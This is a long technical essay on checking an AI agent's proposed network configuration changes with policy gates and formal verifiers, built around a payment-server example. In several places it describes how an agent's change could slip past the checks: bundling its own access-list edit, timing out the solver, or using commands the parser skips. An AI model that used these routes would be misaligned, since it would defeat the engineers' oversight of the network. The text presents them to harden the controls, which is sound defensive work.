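Mining tools derive rules from a network that already works. Birkner and colleagues presented one such tool, Config2Spec, in 2020. *Neural language models for network configuration* (2022) describes how it reads router configurations with the network analyser Batfish and turns them into formal specifications. Kheradmand's tool, Anime, instead infers a set of possible intents that best describe all the observed forwarding behaviour.

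On the company network, a miner could discover that 10.1.7.10 reaches the payment servers and that its traffic crosses W. It might also produce a rule that traffic to the mail server crosses C1, which is true today only because that path has the lowest routing metric. If the team adopted this rule, the wall would block a harmless rerouting. Mined rules are useful for spotting unexpected changes, but an engineer has to decide which of them are requirements rather than accidents of the current configuration.

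### Rules from sample queries

In *MeshAgent*, Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a language model writes code to analyse or alter a graph of a network, for tasks such as adding a switch to a data centre while keeping capacity balanced. They extract invariants from the model's mistakes and write each one as a constraint that pairs a rule in plain English with a short test program.

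Some constraints come directly from the graph, such as which device types are permitted and which types can contain others. For the rest, engineers supply about ten sample queries with correct answers. The model attempts each query, and the system compares its result with the correct answer. If they differ, the model turns the failure into a new constraint, an engineer reviews it, and the system keeps it if the query then succeeds. In one failure, the model removed a switch but left its ports behind, breaking a rule that no component may be left unconnected.

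The system can also abstain when its confidence is low. On a benchmark of 240 queries, with only 14 constraints, 98% of the answers it gave were correct, and it answered 91% of all queries correctly. Without constraints, the figures were 85% and 74%. In a user study with 20 participants, 15 of them interns, it reached 96% and 85% on 200 open-ended questions. Zhou and colleagues then built more constraints from the queries on which it had abstained, and overall accuracy rose to 99%. That last figure is weak evidence of accuracy on new questions, because the test included the queries used to build the extra constraints.

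Constraints that the model wrote without human review gave less stable results, because one wrong constraint could spoil many answers. Writing a constraint by hand took 20.5 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 minutes when a model drafted it and a person reviewed it, so this division of labour looks sensible. The evidence comes from code that manipulates graphs, though, not router diffs. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that they can judge whether a set of constraints is complete only by experiment, since completeness depends on the sample queries.

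### Rules compiled from written policy

Many organisations already have a policy in prose. NOMOS, an October 2026 preprint from the company Corners, describes a compiler that turns such a document into a deterministic gate. The paper reports tests on airline and retail customer service tasks and on a benchmark of planted instructions, but none on networks.

The compiler first splits the document into clauses. A language model then maps each clause to candidate rules five times, choosing conditions from a fixed vocabulary. Ordinary code checks whether each candidate can work at all, and the compiler then keeps the candidates that win a majority. One candidate for the clause about authenticating customers blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could have got past it. A network team could make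 the same mistake with a rule that denies all changes to a device while its management access is broken, because the rule would also deny the repair.

Such defects were common. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. When Yu and colleagues switched off every check in a separate experiment, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

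With the checks on, the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Part of the airline result reflects inactivity, since the agent made only a third as many state-changing calls with the checks on. It still completed more tasks on average (47.6% versus 39.2%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

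The evaluation also compared the compiled gate with a language-model verifier that read the whole conversation before each state-changing call. On the airline tasks, agents completed 47.2% of tasks with the verifier and 47.6% with the gate, which was not a significant difference. The verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 runs, and the runs took 74% longer. The gate needed no model calls and took about three microseconds per decision. When a locally run model served as the verifier, agents succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of tasks, compared with 32% with the gate. The gate uses less time and computation and does not depend on the choice of model, but the comparison does not show that it makes better decisions than a strong verifier.

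For a network, this method works for the policy but not for the invariants. A compiled rule can check the target, time and approval against recorded facts. It has no model of forwarding, so it could not evaluate the waypoint rule.

### Requests with more than one meaning

A request may be ambiguous even when the set of rules is complete. Bilal and colleagues want the system to resolve the ambiguity or reject the request before it generates a change. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that resolves one common kind of ambiguity, which is where to put a new rule in an ordered list.

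Two rules in an access list conflict if some packet matches both and the rules treat it differently, so their order matters. In a large cloud network, researchers found overlaps in 69 of the 237 access lists they examined, and 48 of those lists had more than 20. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 lists contained conflicts. About 18.6% still did after leaving out the simple case of an exception to a broader rule.

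Their method separates the content of the new rule from its position. A language model writes the rule without seeing the existing list, and produces a structured description of what the rule should do. The user checks the description, and Batfish checks that the rule matches it. A program then finds the existing rules that overlap with the new one. It asks the user how to handle a specific packet or route whose treatment depends on whether the new rule comes before or after the middle rule in that group. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, so a rule that overlaps with 100 others would take at most seven questions.

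The search works only if one position can produce what the user wants. Write M(r) for the existing rule that handles an input r, M′(r) for the rule that should handle it after the change, and S* for the new rule. Mondal and colleagues require three conditions:

1. M′(r) is either M(r) or S*, so everything the new rule does not handle stays as it was.
2. If M′(r) = S*, then r matches S*.
3. Suppose r and r′ both match S*, but only r′ should go to S*. Then M(r) must not come after M(r′) in the list.

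The third condition ensures that the new rule can go between the old rules that should keep their traffic and those that should lose it. If a user's answers violated this condition, inserting one rule could not satisfy them, and the list would need a larger rewrite.

In a small test, Mondal and colleagues used GPT-4 to build the routing policies of three routers in an invented network. Their goals included preventing route leaks by keeping two internet providers from reaching each other through the network. Across 14 routing policies, GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly at the first attempt, but the user still had to answer 17 questions about where to place rules. The prototype, which they call a toy demonstration, could insert a rule only at the top or the bottom.

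### When the agent must ask

The same idea gives a condition that a program can test. The agent must ask when two diffs for the same request pass every check but forward some packet differently. In symbols, for diffs a and b, a packet class c and the present network x:

g(a) = g(b) = allow, and paths(x ⊕ a, c) ≠ paths(x ⊕ b, c) for some c.

Suppose the team has written only the isolation rule, and 10.1.7.20 is already on the approved list. The first and fourth proposals contain the same permit line, but the first puts it below the deny line and the fourth puts it at the top. Both pass because neither lets in an unapproved user. But a packet from 10.1.7.20 to 10.2.5.9 on port 443 is dropped under the first proposal and arrives under the fourth. The agent should ask the requester whether this packet should arrive. If the answer is yes, it becomes the reach rule, and from then on the wall rejects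 the first proposal without the agent having to ask again.

Here the ticket makes the answer obvious to a person. It is harder to tell whether "the payment servers" means all 256 addresses in the range or the few in use, since a diff for either reading could pass the three rules. The agent also can't be the only source of alternatives, because an agent that has thought of only one reading will see no ambiguity. A program can list the possible positions for a new line and compare their effects. D has four positions, but they produce only two behaviours, depending on whether the new line is above or below the deny line, so one question is enough.

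A clear request can still contradict a standing rule. *NetInspector* tests whether language models detect these conflicts, using 2,224 synthetic samples with 437 violations. In a typical miss, one rule blocks a group called "dorms" and a new request allows a host. The model finds no conflict because it doesn't check whether the host belongs to the group. In the results table, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 missed 57% of violations, but the abstract gives a range of 35–48% for fine-tuned models, so the exact rate is unclear. A much simpler classifier, trained on hand-picked features, missed 6% but raised more false alarms.

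The NetInspector system makes the model query group membership and paths before it gives a verdict, and its developers report a reduction in missed violations of over 30 percentage points. A wall can go further and leave the verdict to a program as well, since a program can check whether 10.1.7.20 lies inside 10.1.0.0/16 by comparing bits.

### Rules that pass harmful changes

The three rules for the payment servers have two gaps. A diff that replaces the permit line for 10.1.7.10 with one for 10.1.7.20 satisfies all three rules but cuts off an existing user. A diff that opens every port to 10.1.7.20 also satisfies them, because the isolation rule exempts approved addresses entirely. The team can close the first gap by generating a reach rule for every approved address, and the second by isolating approved addresses from all ports except 443. Yu and colleagues found similar gaps in their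 compiled rules. Of the 40 violations that their retail gate let through, 21 fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

A diff can also pass by blocking everything. If D dropped all traffic to the payment servers, the isolation rule would hold, and so would the waypoint rule, because no packet would reach the servers without passing through W. Only a reach rule would make such a diff fail, so each isolation rule needs a reach rule for the traffic that must continue. A typing error can also make a rule empty. If the isolation rule named 10.11.0.0/16, where the company has no users, it would hold whatever happened to the real users' traffic. A program can warn about rules whose packet class matches no known host.

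Mined rules can preserve an old mistake. If a contractor's machine can still reach the payment servers two years after the contract ended, a miner will produce a rule requiring that access, and the wall would reject a diff that removes it. An engineer who reviews mined rules should ask for an owner and a reason for each reach rule, and delete those that have neither.

The failure that is hardest to notice occurs when one model writes both the diff and its test. If the model misreads 10.1.7.20 as 10.1.7.2, it may write a permit line and a reach rule for the wrong host, and the two will agree. In the prototype by Mondal and colleagues, GPT-4 writes both the new rule and the description that Batfish compares it with, so the only independent check on the description's meaning is the user reading it.

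A generated test can also be weaker than the rule it accompanies. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the rule specifies which components may contain which others, but the test returns success as soon as it finds one correct connection. It would miss a wrong connection later in the graph. Running the test on a correct graph could not reveal this fault, so a reviewer should also run each test on a graph built to break the rule.

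### Who may change the rules

The rules need an owner outside the agent's control. The team that runs the payment servers should decide who may use them, and the network team should decide which devices the agent may edit and when. The agent can draft a new rule, but a person with the right authority has to accept it. Neither the agent nor the executor should have write access to the rules file. The wall should record which version of the rules it used for each decision.

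Adding 10.1.7.20 to the approved list must therefore be authorised separately from the diff on D. The list defines who may have access, and the permit line implements it. If one proposal could contain both changes, the isolation rule would give no protection, because the agent's second proposal, which admits all of 10.1.0.0/16, would pass if it also added those 65,536 addresses to the list.

The payments team first decides whether to approve the monitoring host's list entry, based on the requester's identity and stated reason. If it approves, the new version of the rules takes effect, and the wall then tests the agent's diff against that version. If it refuses, the fourth proposal breaks the isolation rule and the wall denies it, however well the agent argues for it.

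Withdrawing access follows the same order. The payments team removes the address from the list and retires its reach rule, which would otherwise make the wall deny the diff that deletes D's permit line. The live network then breaks the isolation rule, because D still has that line. The wall checks the network as it would be after a diff, so it allows the deletion but denies any unrelated change that leaves the violation in place. The deletion should therefore be ready before the new list takes effect.

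Rules also become outdated when nobody edits them. Bilal and colleagues list drift and incomplete translation into device configurations among the usual failures of policy files. If the company reassigns 10.1.7.20 to a different machine, the approved list silently gives that machine access to the payment servers. Each entry should carry an expiry date and the name of its intended host, so that somebody has to confirm the address still belongs to that host before renewing the entry.

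## Check the proposed change against a model of the network

The rules for the payment servers describe where packets end up, so the wall has to compute where packets would go if the executor applied the diff. It applies the diff to a copy of the snapshot, without changing any device, and gives the copy to a verifier. The verifier is a program that computes how the network would behave with those configurations and tests the invariants on the result.

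Verifiers are older than language-model agents, and most of the figures below come from tests that involved no agent. Bilal and colleagues point out that a classical verifier can justify a gate without showing that an agent has ever used that gate successfully.

It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, so that a diff with a misspelt keyword fails at once and only plausible diffs take minutes of computing.

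| Check | Input | A failure returns | A pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | The diff | The malformed line or field | The lines are well formed |
| Parsing and local checks | All configurations | An undefined name, a duplicate address | The configurations fit together on these points |
| Routing simulation | Also the working links and outside announcements | A report that routing never settles | Routing settles, and these are its forwarding tables |
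| Analysis of all packets | Forwarding tables, filters, invariants | The packets that break an invariant | No packet breaks one in this routing outcome |
| Solver search | Configurations, permitted failures, invariants | A failure, a routing outcome and a packet | No permitted failure or outcome breaks an invariant |

### Schema, parsing and local checks

A YANG schema check examines only the diff and takes almost no compute. It rejects port 70,000 because the highest port number is 65,535. All four of the agent's proposals pass it.

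*Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the verifier Batfish parses every configuration in the network. Batfish parses each manufacturer's text in full and converts it to one common representation, so an OSPF cost of 500 on an interface looks the same whether the router came from Cisco or Arista. Earlier tools used text patterns to extract a few settings and could miss a line that affected routing.

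Once the configurations share a format, a program can compare them to find faults such as two interfaces with the same address or a BGP session configured on only one side. Most of these checks involve one or two devices, which makes the fault easy to locate. If a router refers to an undefined routing policy, a search for undefined names finds the mistake much faster than an engineer working backwards from a lost packet.

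### Simulate the routing

The verifier next computes the forwarding tables that the routers would produce. Suppose the company's links have these OSPF costs:

```
A-C1 10    C1-W 10    W-D 10        A to D through W:   30
A-C2 40    C2-D 10                  A to D through C2:  50
```

For the payment range, A's next hop is C1, C1's next hop is W, and both W and C2 send packets straight to D. Batfish computes this result by simulating the routers' exchange of routes until their tables stop changing. It finishes OSPF before starting BGP because BGP's route selection depends on OSPF's paths, and the opposite order would force it to compute many BGP routes twice. It also needs the filters at this stage because an access list can block the connection two routers use to exchange BGP routes.

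The effect of a diff depends on settings it doesn't touch. Diff 3 adds a static route on A that sends payment traffic to C2. With the costs above, the traffic takes a detour through C2 to D. But suppose the operators had put a cost of 10 on A–C2 and 50 on C2–D. A's lowest-cost path to D would still go through W, at 30 against 60, but C2's would now go through A, at 40 against 50. With diff 3 in place, A would send payment packets to C2 and C2 would send them back, creating a loop.

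Some networks can settle on more than one set of routes. Brown and colleagues give the example of two border routers that each prefer an outside route learned through the other. In practice, the result depends on which router receives the route first. A naive simulation that updates both routers at the same moment never finishes, because each router repeatedly withdraws its own route when it receives the other's, then announces it again. Batfish prevents neighbours from exchanging routes simultaneously and breaks ties by order of arrival. This gives the same answer on every run, which is useful for comparing two snapshots, but it is only one of the outcomes the real routers might reach.

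Brown and colleagues measured the current version of Batfish on 11 real networks with 75 to 2,735 devices. The whole analysis finished in minutes, which is fast enough for a planned change in a night-time window. The current version computed forwarding tables about a thousand times faster than the original. Batfish also finds real faults. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, which introduced the tool in 2015, reports many violations in the configurations of two large university networks. The operators confirmed most of them as errors and fixed several within a day.

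### Why test packets are not enough

Engineers usually test a change with ping or traceroute, which send individual packets and show what happens to them. After diff 2, which permits all 65,536 user addresses, tests from 10.1.7.20 and 10.1.7.10 both succeed. Only a test from an address that should be blocked reveals the problem.

Random testing would expose diff 2 quickly because its hole is large, but it would probably miss a small hole. If a diff let in one wrong address on one wrong port, packets with random user addresses and random destination ports would hit the hole about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

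Trying every packet is impossible. Filters commonly examine five fields of a packet's header: the source and destination addresses (32 bits each), the source and destination ports (16 bits each) and the protocol (8 bits). That makes 104 bits, and

2¹⁰⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³¹

different headers. At a billion packets a second, the test would take some 640 trillion years. Packets from the users to the payment servers are a tiny part of this space, since the first 16 bits of the source and the first 24 bits of the destination are fixed. The remaining 64 bits still allow 1.8 × 10¹⁹ headers, or almost 600 years of testing.

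D's access list, however, divides these packets into only two groups. It passes TCP packets from 10.1.7.10 to port 443 and drops the rest. The first group has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, headers, because 8 bits of the destination address and 16 bits of the source port are free. A and C1 forward by destination range alone, and so does W if it lets payment traffic through after inspection, so none of them splits either group further. A verifier can therefore determine what happens to all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ packets by following two groups through the network.

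### Header space analysis

Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012) turned this grouping into a general method in *Header Space Analysis*. They treat a header as a string of L bits with no meaning attached, so every possible header is a point in the space {0,1}ᴸ. A pattern of 0, 1 and x, where x stands for either value, describes a group of headers. With four bits, 10xx covers 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011.

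The model represents each device as a function that takes a group of headers arriving at a port and returns the groups that leave, with their ports. Links connect the output of one function to the input of the next. To test reachability, the program starts with all headers a sender could produce and applies the functions along every path. The headers that remain at the destination are exactly those that can reach it. If a device rewrites addresses, the program runs the functions backwards to recover the headers the sender must have sent.

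An access list requires subtraction, because each line handles only what the lines above it have left over. For example, removing 1011 from 10xx leaves

100x ∪ 10x0.

The result needs one pattern for each bit that the removed pattern fixes and the original leaves open. The first line of D's list fixes 56 such bits (32 for the source address, 8 for the protocol and 16 for the port), so writing out "everything else to 10.2.5.0/24" takes 56 patterns. A longer list would multiply that number. Kazemian and colleagues avoid most of this growth by storing "this group minus that group" and doing the subtraction only when they need the result. Their loop test ran more than 400 times slower without this technique.

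The method was tested on Stanford University's backbone, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access-list rules. Compression reduced the forwarding entries to about 4,200. On a laptop, building the model took 151 seconds, a reachability test averaged 13 seconds, and a search for loops from 30 ports took 560 seconds. The search found 12 paths on which packets would circle until the counter in their headers ran out.

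Kazemian and colleagues also simulated a typing error much like the mistyped range on router A. Stanford's backbone routers had a rule to drop packets for unused university addresses. If someone typed /16 instead of /14 in that rule, packets for some of those addresses would go out to the internet provider and come back. The program found the loop in under ten minutes and identified the forwarding rule the packets had matched.

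The running time is roughly proportional to the length of the longest path times the square of the number of rules in a router, as long as each group of headers matches only a few rules on each device. That assumption is plausible for ordinary networks, where most rules concern destinations and core routers have broad rules. It is less plausible when filters divide the header space in many different ways.

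Since early 2018, Batfish has instead stored groups of packets as binary decision diagrams, which test one header bit after another and merge all branches that lead to the same answer. For the range 10.2.5.0/24, a diagram tests 24 bits of the destination address and ignores the other 80 bits of the five fields. Brown and colleagues needed 261 yes-or-no variables for the header and at most six more for any of their 11 networks, so describing a packet in a larger network does not take many more variables.

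One of those extra variables can be used to check the waypoint rule. It starts at 0 for every packet and becomes 1 when the packet passes through W. If any group of packets reaches the payment servers with the variable still at 0, the rule is broken and that group is a counterexample.

Exhaustive analysis can also cause false refusals. The reach rule covers packets from 10.1.7.20 with any source port, including the low numbers that ordinary client programs don't use. If W drops packets with low source ports, the rule fails even though the monitoring host works. Brown and colleagues often found such violations in correctly configured networks, and they now supply defaults that leave out these packets. A team that accepts the defaults should check what they exclude, because an attacker can choose any source port.

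### Recheck only what a change affects

Most changes affect a minority of packets, so a verifier can save time by checking only the affected groups. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea to the forwarding rules that a central controller sends to a network's devices.

VeriFlow divides packets into equivalence classes. Two packets belong to the same class if every device treats them identically. When a new rule arrives, the program looks up the existing rules that overlap with it, computes the affected classes, represents the path of each class as a graph and tests the invariants on those graphs.

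The mistyped range on router A shows that a change may require little checking. A new forwarding rule on C1 for 10.2.5.0/25 affects only the addresses from 10.2.5.0 to 10.2.5.127. These addresses form one class if no other rule divides them. The graph for that class now leads from C1 back to A instead of on to W, so a reachability test fails after a few steps.

Khurshid and colleagues simulated a network of 172 routers, loaded 5 million BGP entries and replayed 90,000 recorded updates. Checks took 0.38 milliseconds on average, and 97.8% took less than one millisecond. They were this fast because 94.5% of the updates affected a single class. The slowest check took 159 milliseconds, for an update that affected 511 classes. Link failures took much longer to check, 1.15 seconds on average and 4.05 at most, since two thirds of them changed more than 1,000 classes.

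These times don't include any routing simulation, because VeriFlow takes finished forwarding rules as input. A diff that raises one OSPF cost may change the forwarding tables of fifty routers, so a wall for configuration changes needs a simulator like Batfish to compute those tables before such a check can run.

When one event affects very many classes, Khurshid and colleagues suggest installing the rules immediately and finishing the check in parallel. That may be sensible after a cable has failed, but it isn't acceptable for an agent's diff, which can wait a few seconds and must not reach a device unchecked.

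### Search every failure and routing outcome

A simulation shows how the routers settle in one situation, with a particular set of links up and particular routes announced by the neighbours. Batfish would need six runs to test single link failures on the company network, which has five links. Testing every pair of simultaneous failures in a network of 500 links would take 124,750 runs.

Minesweeper, which Beckett, Gupta, Mahajan and Walker published in 2017, searches these situations together. It translates the configurations into logical conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, a general program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. On the company network, the values to find would include the state of each link, the route each router selects and the bits of one packet's header. One condition might be that A selects the cheapest route it hears over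 a working link. The last condition is the opposite of the invariant:

N(links, routes, packet) ∧ ¬P(links, routes, packet)

N holds when the routers behave as configured, and P is the invariant. If the solver finds values that satisfy N but violate P, they are a counterexample. If it proves there are none, the invariant holds in every situation N describes.

For the waypoint rule with at most one failed link, the solver could return "A–C1 down, TCP from 10.1.7.10 to 10.2.5.9 on port 443, path A–C2–D". This weakness already exists in the live network, so a wall that applied the test to the waypoint rule would reject every diff, including the harmless diff 4.

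Thorough checking takes a lot of computation. *Plankton* (2019), which presents a competing tool, says that Minesweeper could not handle networks of more than a few hundred devices in reasonable time, based on Minesweeper's own published experiments. The paper argues that a general solver makes the problem harder than necessary, because routing protocols are simple algorithms that ordinary software can run quickly. Plankton therefore executes a model of the protocols and systematically explores the possible outcomes.

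Another way to reduce the computation is to check each router separately. In *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), an engineer describes which routes each router may pass on over time, and the solver checks every router against its neighbours' descriptions. *CB-VER* (2026) continues the work on modular verification. Each problem is smaller, but a counterexample may mean either that the network is faulty or only that an engineer's description was too loose to prove the property.

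A solver can also run out of time. The system in *Verifying Isolation Properties in the Presence of Middleboxes* (2014) reports that a counterexample exists, that none exists, or that the check timed out. The wall can only allow or deny a change, so it must deny any change whose check times out. Otherwise, an agent could get a bad change through by making it too complicated to check in time.

*Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè, 2026) uses a language model to write the logical conditions and a solver to draw the conclusions. The prototype, TypoNet, built 128 general rules in three hours for $18.60 on an emulated network of 515 devices. A second program tried to refute each rule with evidence from the network. When Hè moved the rules to an emulated network of 1,191 devices, 118 of the rules needed no change. Once the network model is built, the solver can work out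 in milliseconds what a change would break. The results are preliminary, and the network model's predictions matched 97.4% of the behaviour held back for testing. An error rate of 2.6% is acceptable for helping an engineer find a fault but too high for the only check before a configuration change.

### Compare the network before and after

All these methods need invariants, and few teams have a complete list of them. A diff instead compares the changed network with the original. The verifier computes the paths of every packet class in both and lists the classes whose paths differ. For a small request, an engineer can usually say which classes should appear, even if nobody can specify what the whole network should do.

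For the monitoring ticket, the intended class c* is TCP traffic from 10.1.7.20 to port 443 on the payment servers. The requirement has two parts:

- In the new network, c* reaches the payment servers by the path A–C1–W–D.
- For every packet class c outside c*, paths(x ⊕ a, c) = paths(x, c).

The comparison catches both harmful diffs that passed the three rules earlier. It shows that one removes 10.1.7.10's access and the other adds traffic from 10.1.7.20 on 65,535 ports that nobody requested.

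A few changed lines may cause a large disruption, and a long edit may do nothing, so *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) uses Batfish to compare forwarding behaviour. It derives a list of properties from a working network, such as "traffic from router r can reach range p", and counts each property that a repair newly breaks as a regression. Its networks have 20 to 754 nodes.

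Properties at that level of detail would not be enough for the payment servers. Some traffic from A can already reach the servers, because 10.1.7.10 has access. If "can reach" means that at least one packet gets through, the property is true before and after diff 2, even though diff 2 raises the number of addresses with access from one to 65,536. The comparison has to work on packet classes, including their source addresses and ports.

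Campion, a tool from 2021, compares two router configurations directly, without computing paths through the network. It reports which packets or routes the two treat differently and which lines cause the difference. A wall could run it on D's configuration before and after a diff. The comparison is quick, but it can't show whether a change on D affects anything several routers away.

*Relational Network Verification* (2024) describes the tool Rela and tests it on past changes to a global backbone. Engineers write down how traffic should move and add a "nochange" rule for all other traffic. Rela then checks every class of traffic in simulations of the network before and after the change. In one case, the first version of a change produced 15 counterexamples to the intended movement and 17 to the nochange rule. Some of the unexpected differences were acceptable, so the engineers added a rule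 that permitted them. On a later version, Rela reported 15 and 24 counterexamples, which showed that the change misrouted the traffic it was meant to move and harmed other traffic too. Rela passed the correct version without manual inspection.

The case also shows that this method takes work, because somebody had to look at the unexpected differences and decide which were harmless. The work is small for a change to one line in an access list and large for a new core router, which may legitimately change thousands of paths.

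Comparing the network before and after the change also misses existing faults, such as a former contractor's access to the payment servers, so the invariants have to cover them. The statement of what should change must come from the approved request, not from the agent, because an agent that misread an address could repeat the error in both the diff and the statement.

### The four diffs

Suppose the payments team has approved the monitoring host, so 10.1.7.20 is on the list of approved addresses. The policy gate would already have stopped diff 3 for editing router A, but its result here shows what the invariants add. With all links working, the verifier returns these verdicts:

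| Diff | Reach | Isolate | Waypoint | Changes in traffic to the payment servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permit line below the deny line | Fails | Holds | Holds | None |
| 2. Permit line for all users at the top | Holds | Fails | Holds | 65,535 more addresses get in on port 443 |
| 3. Permit line at the top, static route via C2 | Holds | Holds | Fails | 10.1.7.20 gets in, and all user traffic takes the spare path |
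| 4. Permit line at the top | Holds | Holds | Holds | 10.1.7.20 gets in on port 443 |

Each failure comes with a counterexample:

Diff 1 breaks reachability. A TCP packet from 10.1.7.20 to 10.2.5.9 on port 443 travels from A through C1 and W to D, where the rule "deny everything else to 10.2.5.0/24" drops it.

diff 2   breaks isolate
   packet   TCP, 10.1.7.11 to 10.2.5.9, port 443
   path     A - C1 - W - D - payment servers
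   result   delivered; 10.1.7.11 is not an approved address

diff 3   breaks waypoint
   packet   TCP, 10.1.7.20 to 10.2.5.9, port 443
   path     A - C2 - D - payment servers
   result   delivered without passing W
```

In diff 1, the deny line matches the packet first, so D never reaches the new permit line. The comparison reveals the mistake even without a reach rule, because a diff meant to grant access must be wrong if it changes no traffic.

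An SMT solver normally returns one example packet, so an engineer who saw only 10.1.7.11 might think that diff 2 let just one unapproved host through. Header space analysis returns the whole set, which contains 65,534 unapproved addresses. The wall should report that number along with the example.

Diff 3 may not even give the monitoring host a working connection. Its packets reach the servers through C2, but D sends the replies through W because that path has a lower routing metric. Many firewalls are stateful, which means they let replies through only if the packets that opened the connection also passed through them. If W is one of them, it would drop these replies. The reach rule would still hold because it covers only one direction. Batfish can test the round trip by first computing which connections each firewall would have recorded and then following the replies. For a service that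 has to reply, the team should write the reach rule to cover the round trip.

Diff 4 passes all three rules. The comparison shows that one class of 2²⁴ headers, previously dropped, is now delivered through W, and that nothing else has changed.

### What the model leaves out

These verifiers compute where packets may go but not how much traffic each link will carry, so they can approve a path that is too slow to use. A diff that moves the nightly backups onto the link between C1 and W might satisfy every rule and still fill the link, so that card payments time out. Khurshid and colleagues say that VeriFlow lacks the buffer sizes it would need to check some performance rules, though they see no fundamental obstacle to adding them.

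A simulation also leaves out the seconds or minutes of disruption before routers agree, because it produces only the tables they hold afterward. Kazemian and colleagues apply header space analysis to snapshots, so they can detect only problems that last longer than the interval between two snapshots.

A router's software can crash on a valid configuration line or fail to install a rule it has accepted. No analysis of the configuration will predict these failures. Errors in the verifier's own model can also make any of the verdicts above wrong.

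Most of these tools also compare only the network's states before and after the whole change. Suppose a diff deletes D's deny line and then adds a corrected one. If D applies each command immediately, the payment servers are open to every user between the two commands, even though the network satisfies the isolation rule before and after the change. VeriFlow would catch this in a network with a central controller, because it checks every rule as it is added or removed. A wall that checks whole diffs has to test each intermediate state or make sure the device applies all the lines at once.

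## Find where the model differs from the devices

When a verifier proves that no packet breaks an invariant, the proof covers the forwarding tables and filters that the verifier computed. The devices compute their own tables from the same configurations, using the manufacturers' software. If the two results differ, packets on the real network may break the invariant even though the proof is correct.

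If the model drops a packet that the real network delivers, the isolation rule can pass while unapproved users reach the payment servers. If the model delivers a packet that the real network drops, the reach rule can pass while the monitoring host stays cut off. Both errors can also cause false refusals, because a packet wrongly dropped in the model can fail a reach rule and one wrongly delivered can fail an isolation rule.

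### Lines that the parser skips

A parser that meets an unknown command often skips it and continues. Suppose the agent proposes two new lines for router D, and USERS is a named group that contains 10.1.0.0/16:

```
router D, server-facing interface
 + permit TCP port 443 from 10.1.7.20
 + permit TCP port 443 from group USERS
   permit TCP port 443 from 10.1.7.10
   deny everything else to 10.2.5.0/24
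   permit the rest
```

If the parser doesn't support named groups, the verifier tests the list without the second line. All three rules for the payment servers hold, and the comparison with the old network shows only the access requested in the ticket. The wall allows the diff, and D opens the payment servers to 65,536 addresses.

The wall should therefore deny any diff that adds, changes or deletes a line the parser did not fully interpret. Deletions matter because removing a skipped line changes nothing in the model but may change a lot on the device.

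Skipped lines elsewhere in the network are harder to handle. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave Batfish six simplified Arista configurations of 62 to 82 lines each, and it failed to recognise 38 to 42 lines in each. Some of these lines controlled status lights or temperature monitoring, which don't affect forwarding. Others enabled MPLS, a technique that forwards packets by short labels instead of IP addresses. A wall would be useless if it denied every diff because of the status lights, but if it ignored the MPLS lines, it would check a model that differs from the real network. A team can keep a list of commands that engineers have confirmed do not affect forwarding, and have any other unrecognised command block the agent's changes until somebody has classified it.

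Sometimes the model discards a command that the parser recognizes. In another test by Krentsel and colleagues, with three routers in a row, Batfish ignored the line that gave an interface its address because it came before the line that turns the interface into a routed port. Batfish was built for the opposite order. It computed that the middle router could not reach one of its neighbours, although Arista's own software accepted the configuration and connected all three. A wall relying on this result would have refused a working change. To catch discarded lines, the wall can read back the settings that the verifier derived from each touched line and compare them with the typed diff. If the diff assigns an address and the modelled interface has none, the wall should deny the diff and report the mismatch.

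How often this happens depends on the network. Krentsel and most of the co-authors work at Google, and when they tried Batfish on 1,500 of the company's production configurations in 2025, all of them failed to parse because of unsupported features. But Brown and colleagues ran Batfish successfully on 11 real networks. Krentsel and colleagues also surveyed 30 network engineers, and 74% of those who knew about verification tools named missing protocols or features among the biggest barriers to using them. The sample is small and came partly from personal referrals. A team can easily check its own network by parsing its configurations and counting the warnings.

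### Commands that mean different things on different devices

A parser can also read a line correctly but give it the wrong meaning. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a BGP command that removes private network numbers from the list of networks a route has crossed. One manufacturer's routers remove all of them, while another's stop at the first public number. BGP generally prefers routes with shorter lists, so this difference can change which route routers choose several networks away.

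Ye and colleagues built Hoyan, the verifier for the network that connects Alibaba's data centres around the world. Before they modelled the differences in behaviour between manufacturers' devices, Hoyan's accuracy was below 60% for 79% of address ranges and below 20% for some. They report near-100% accuracy after finding on the order of ten of these behaviours and correcting the model. A few unknown behaviours can lower accuracy this much because routers pass their choices on to their neighbours.

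Many of the differences concern cases that the configuration does not cover. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 newly discovered behaviours, including whether a router accepts a route when its configuration refers to an undefined routing policy. A typo in the policy's name could therefore cause one device to accept every route and another to accept none.

In one case, an operator wanted to move traffic for certain IPv6 addresses to another internet provider, but typed "ip-prefix" where the router needed "ipv6-prefix". On that manufacturer's routers, "ip-prefix" checks only IPv4 addresses and lets all IPv6 routes through. Hoyan confirmed that the intended traffic would move, but it also predicted overloaded links. After the operator added a rule that other routes should stay unchanged, Hoyan found that the change would redirect all the other IPv6 routes.

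Some protocols are missing from the model altogether. Batfish does not support RSVP-TE, which reserves paths through a network, and Hoyan did not support the traffic-engineering extension of the routing protocol IS-IS until March 2023. The wall should treat a command for an unsupported feature like an unparsed line, even if the parser recognises its syntax. It also helps to record which commands the team has tested on which device types and software versions. The verifier's approval alone should not be enough to pass a diff that uses an untested combination.

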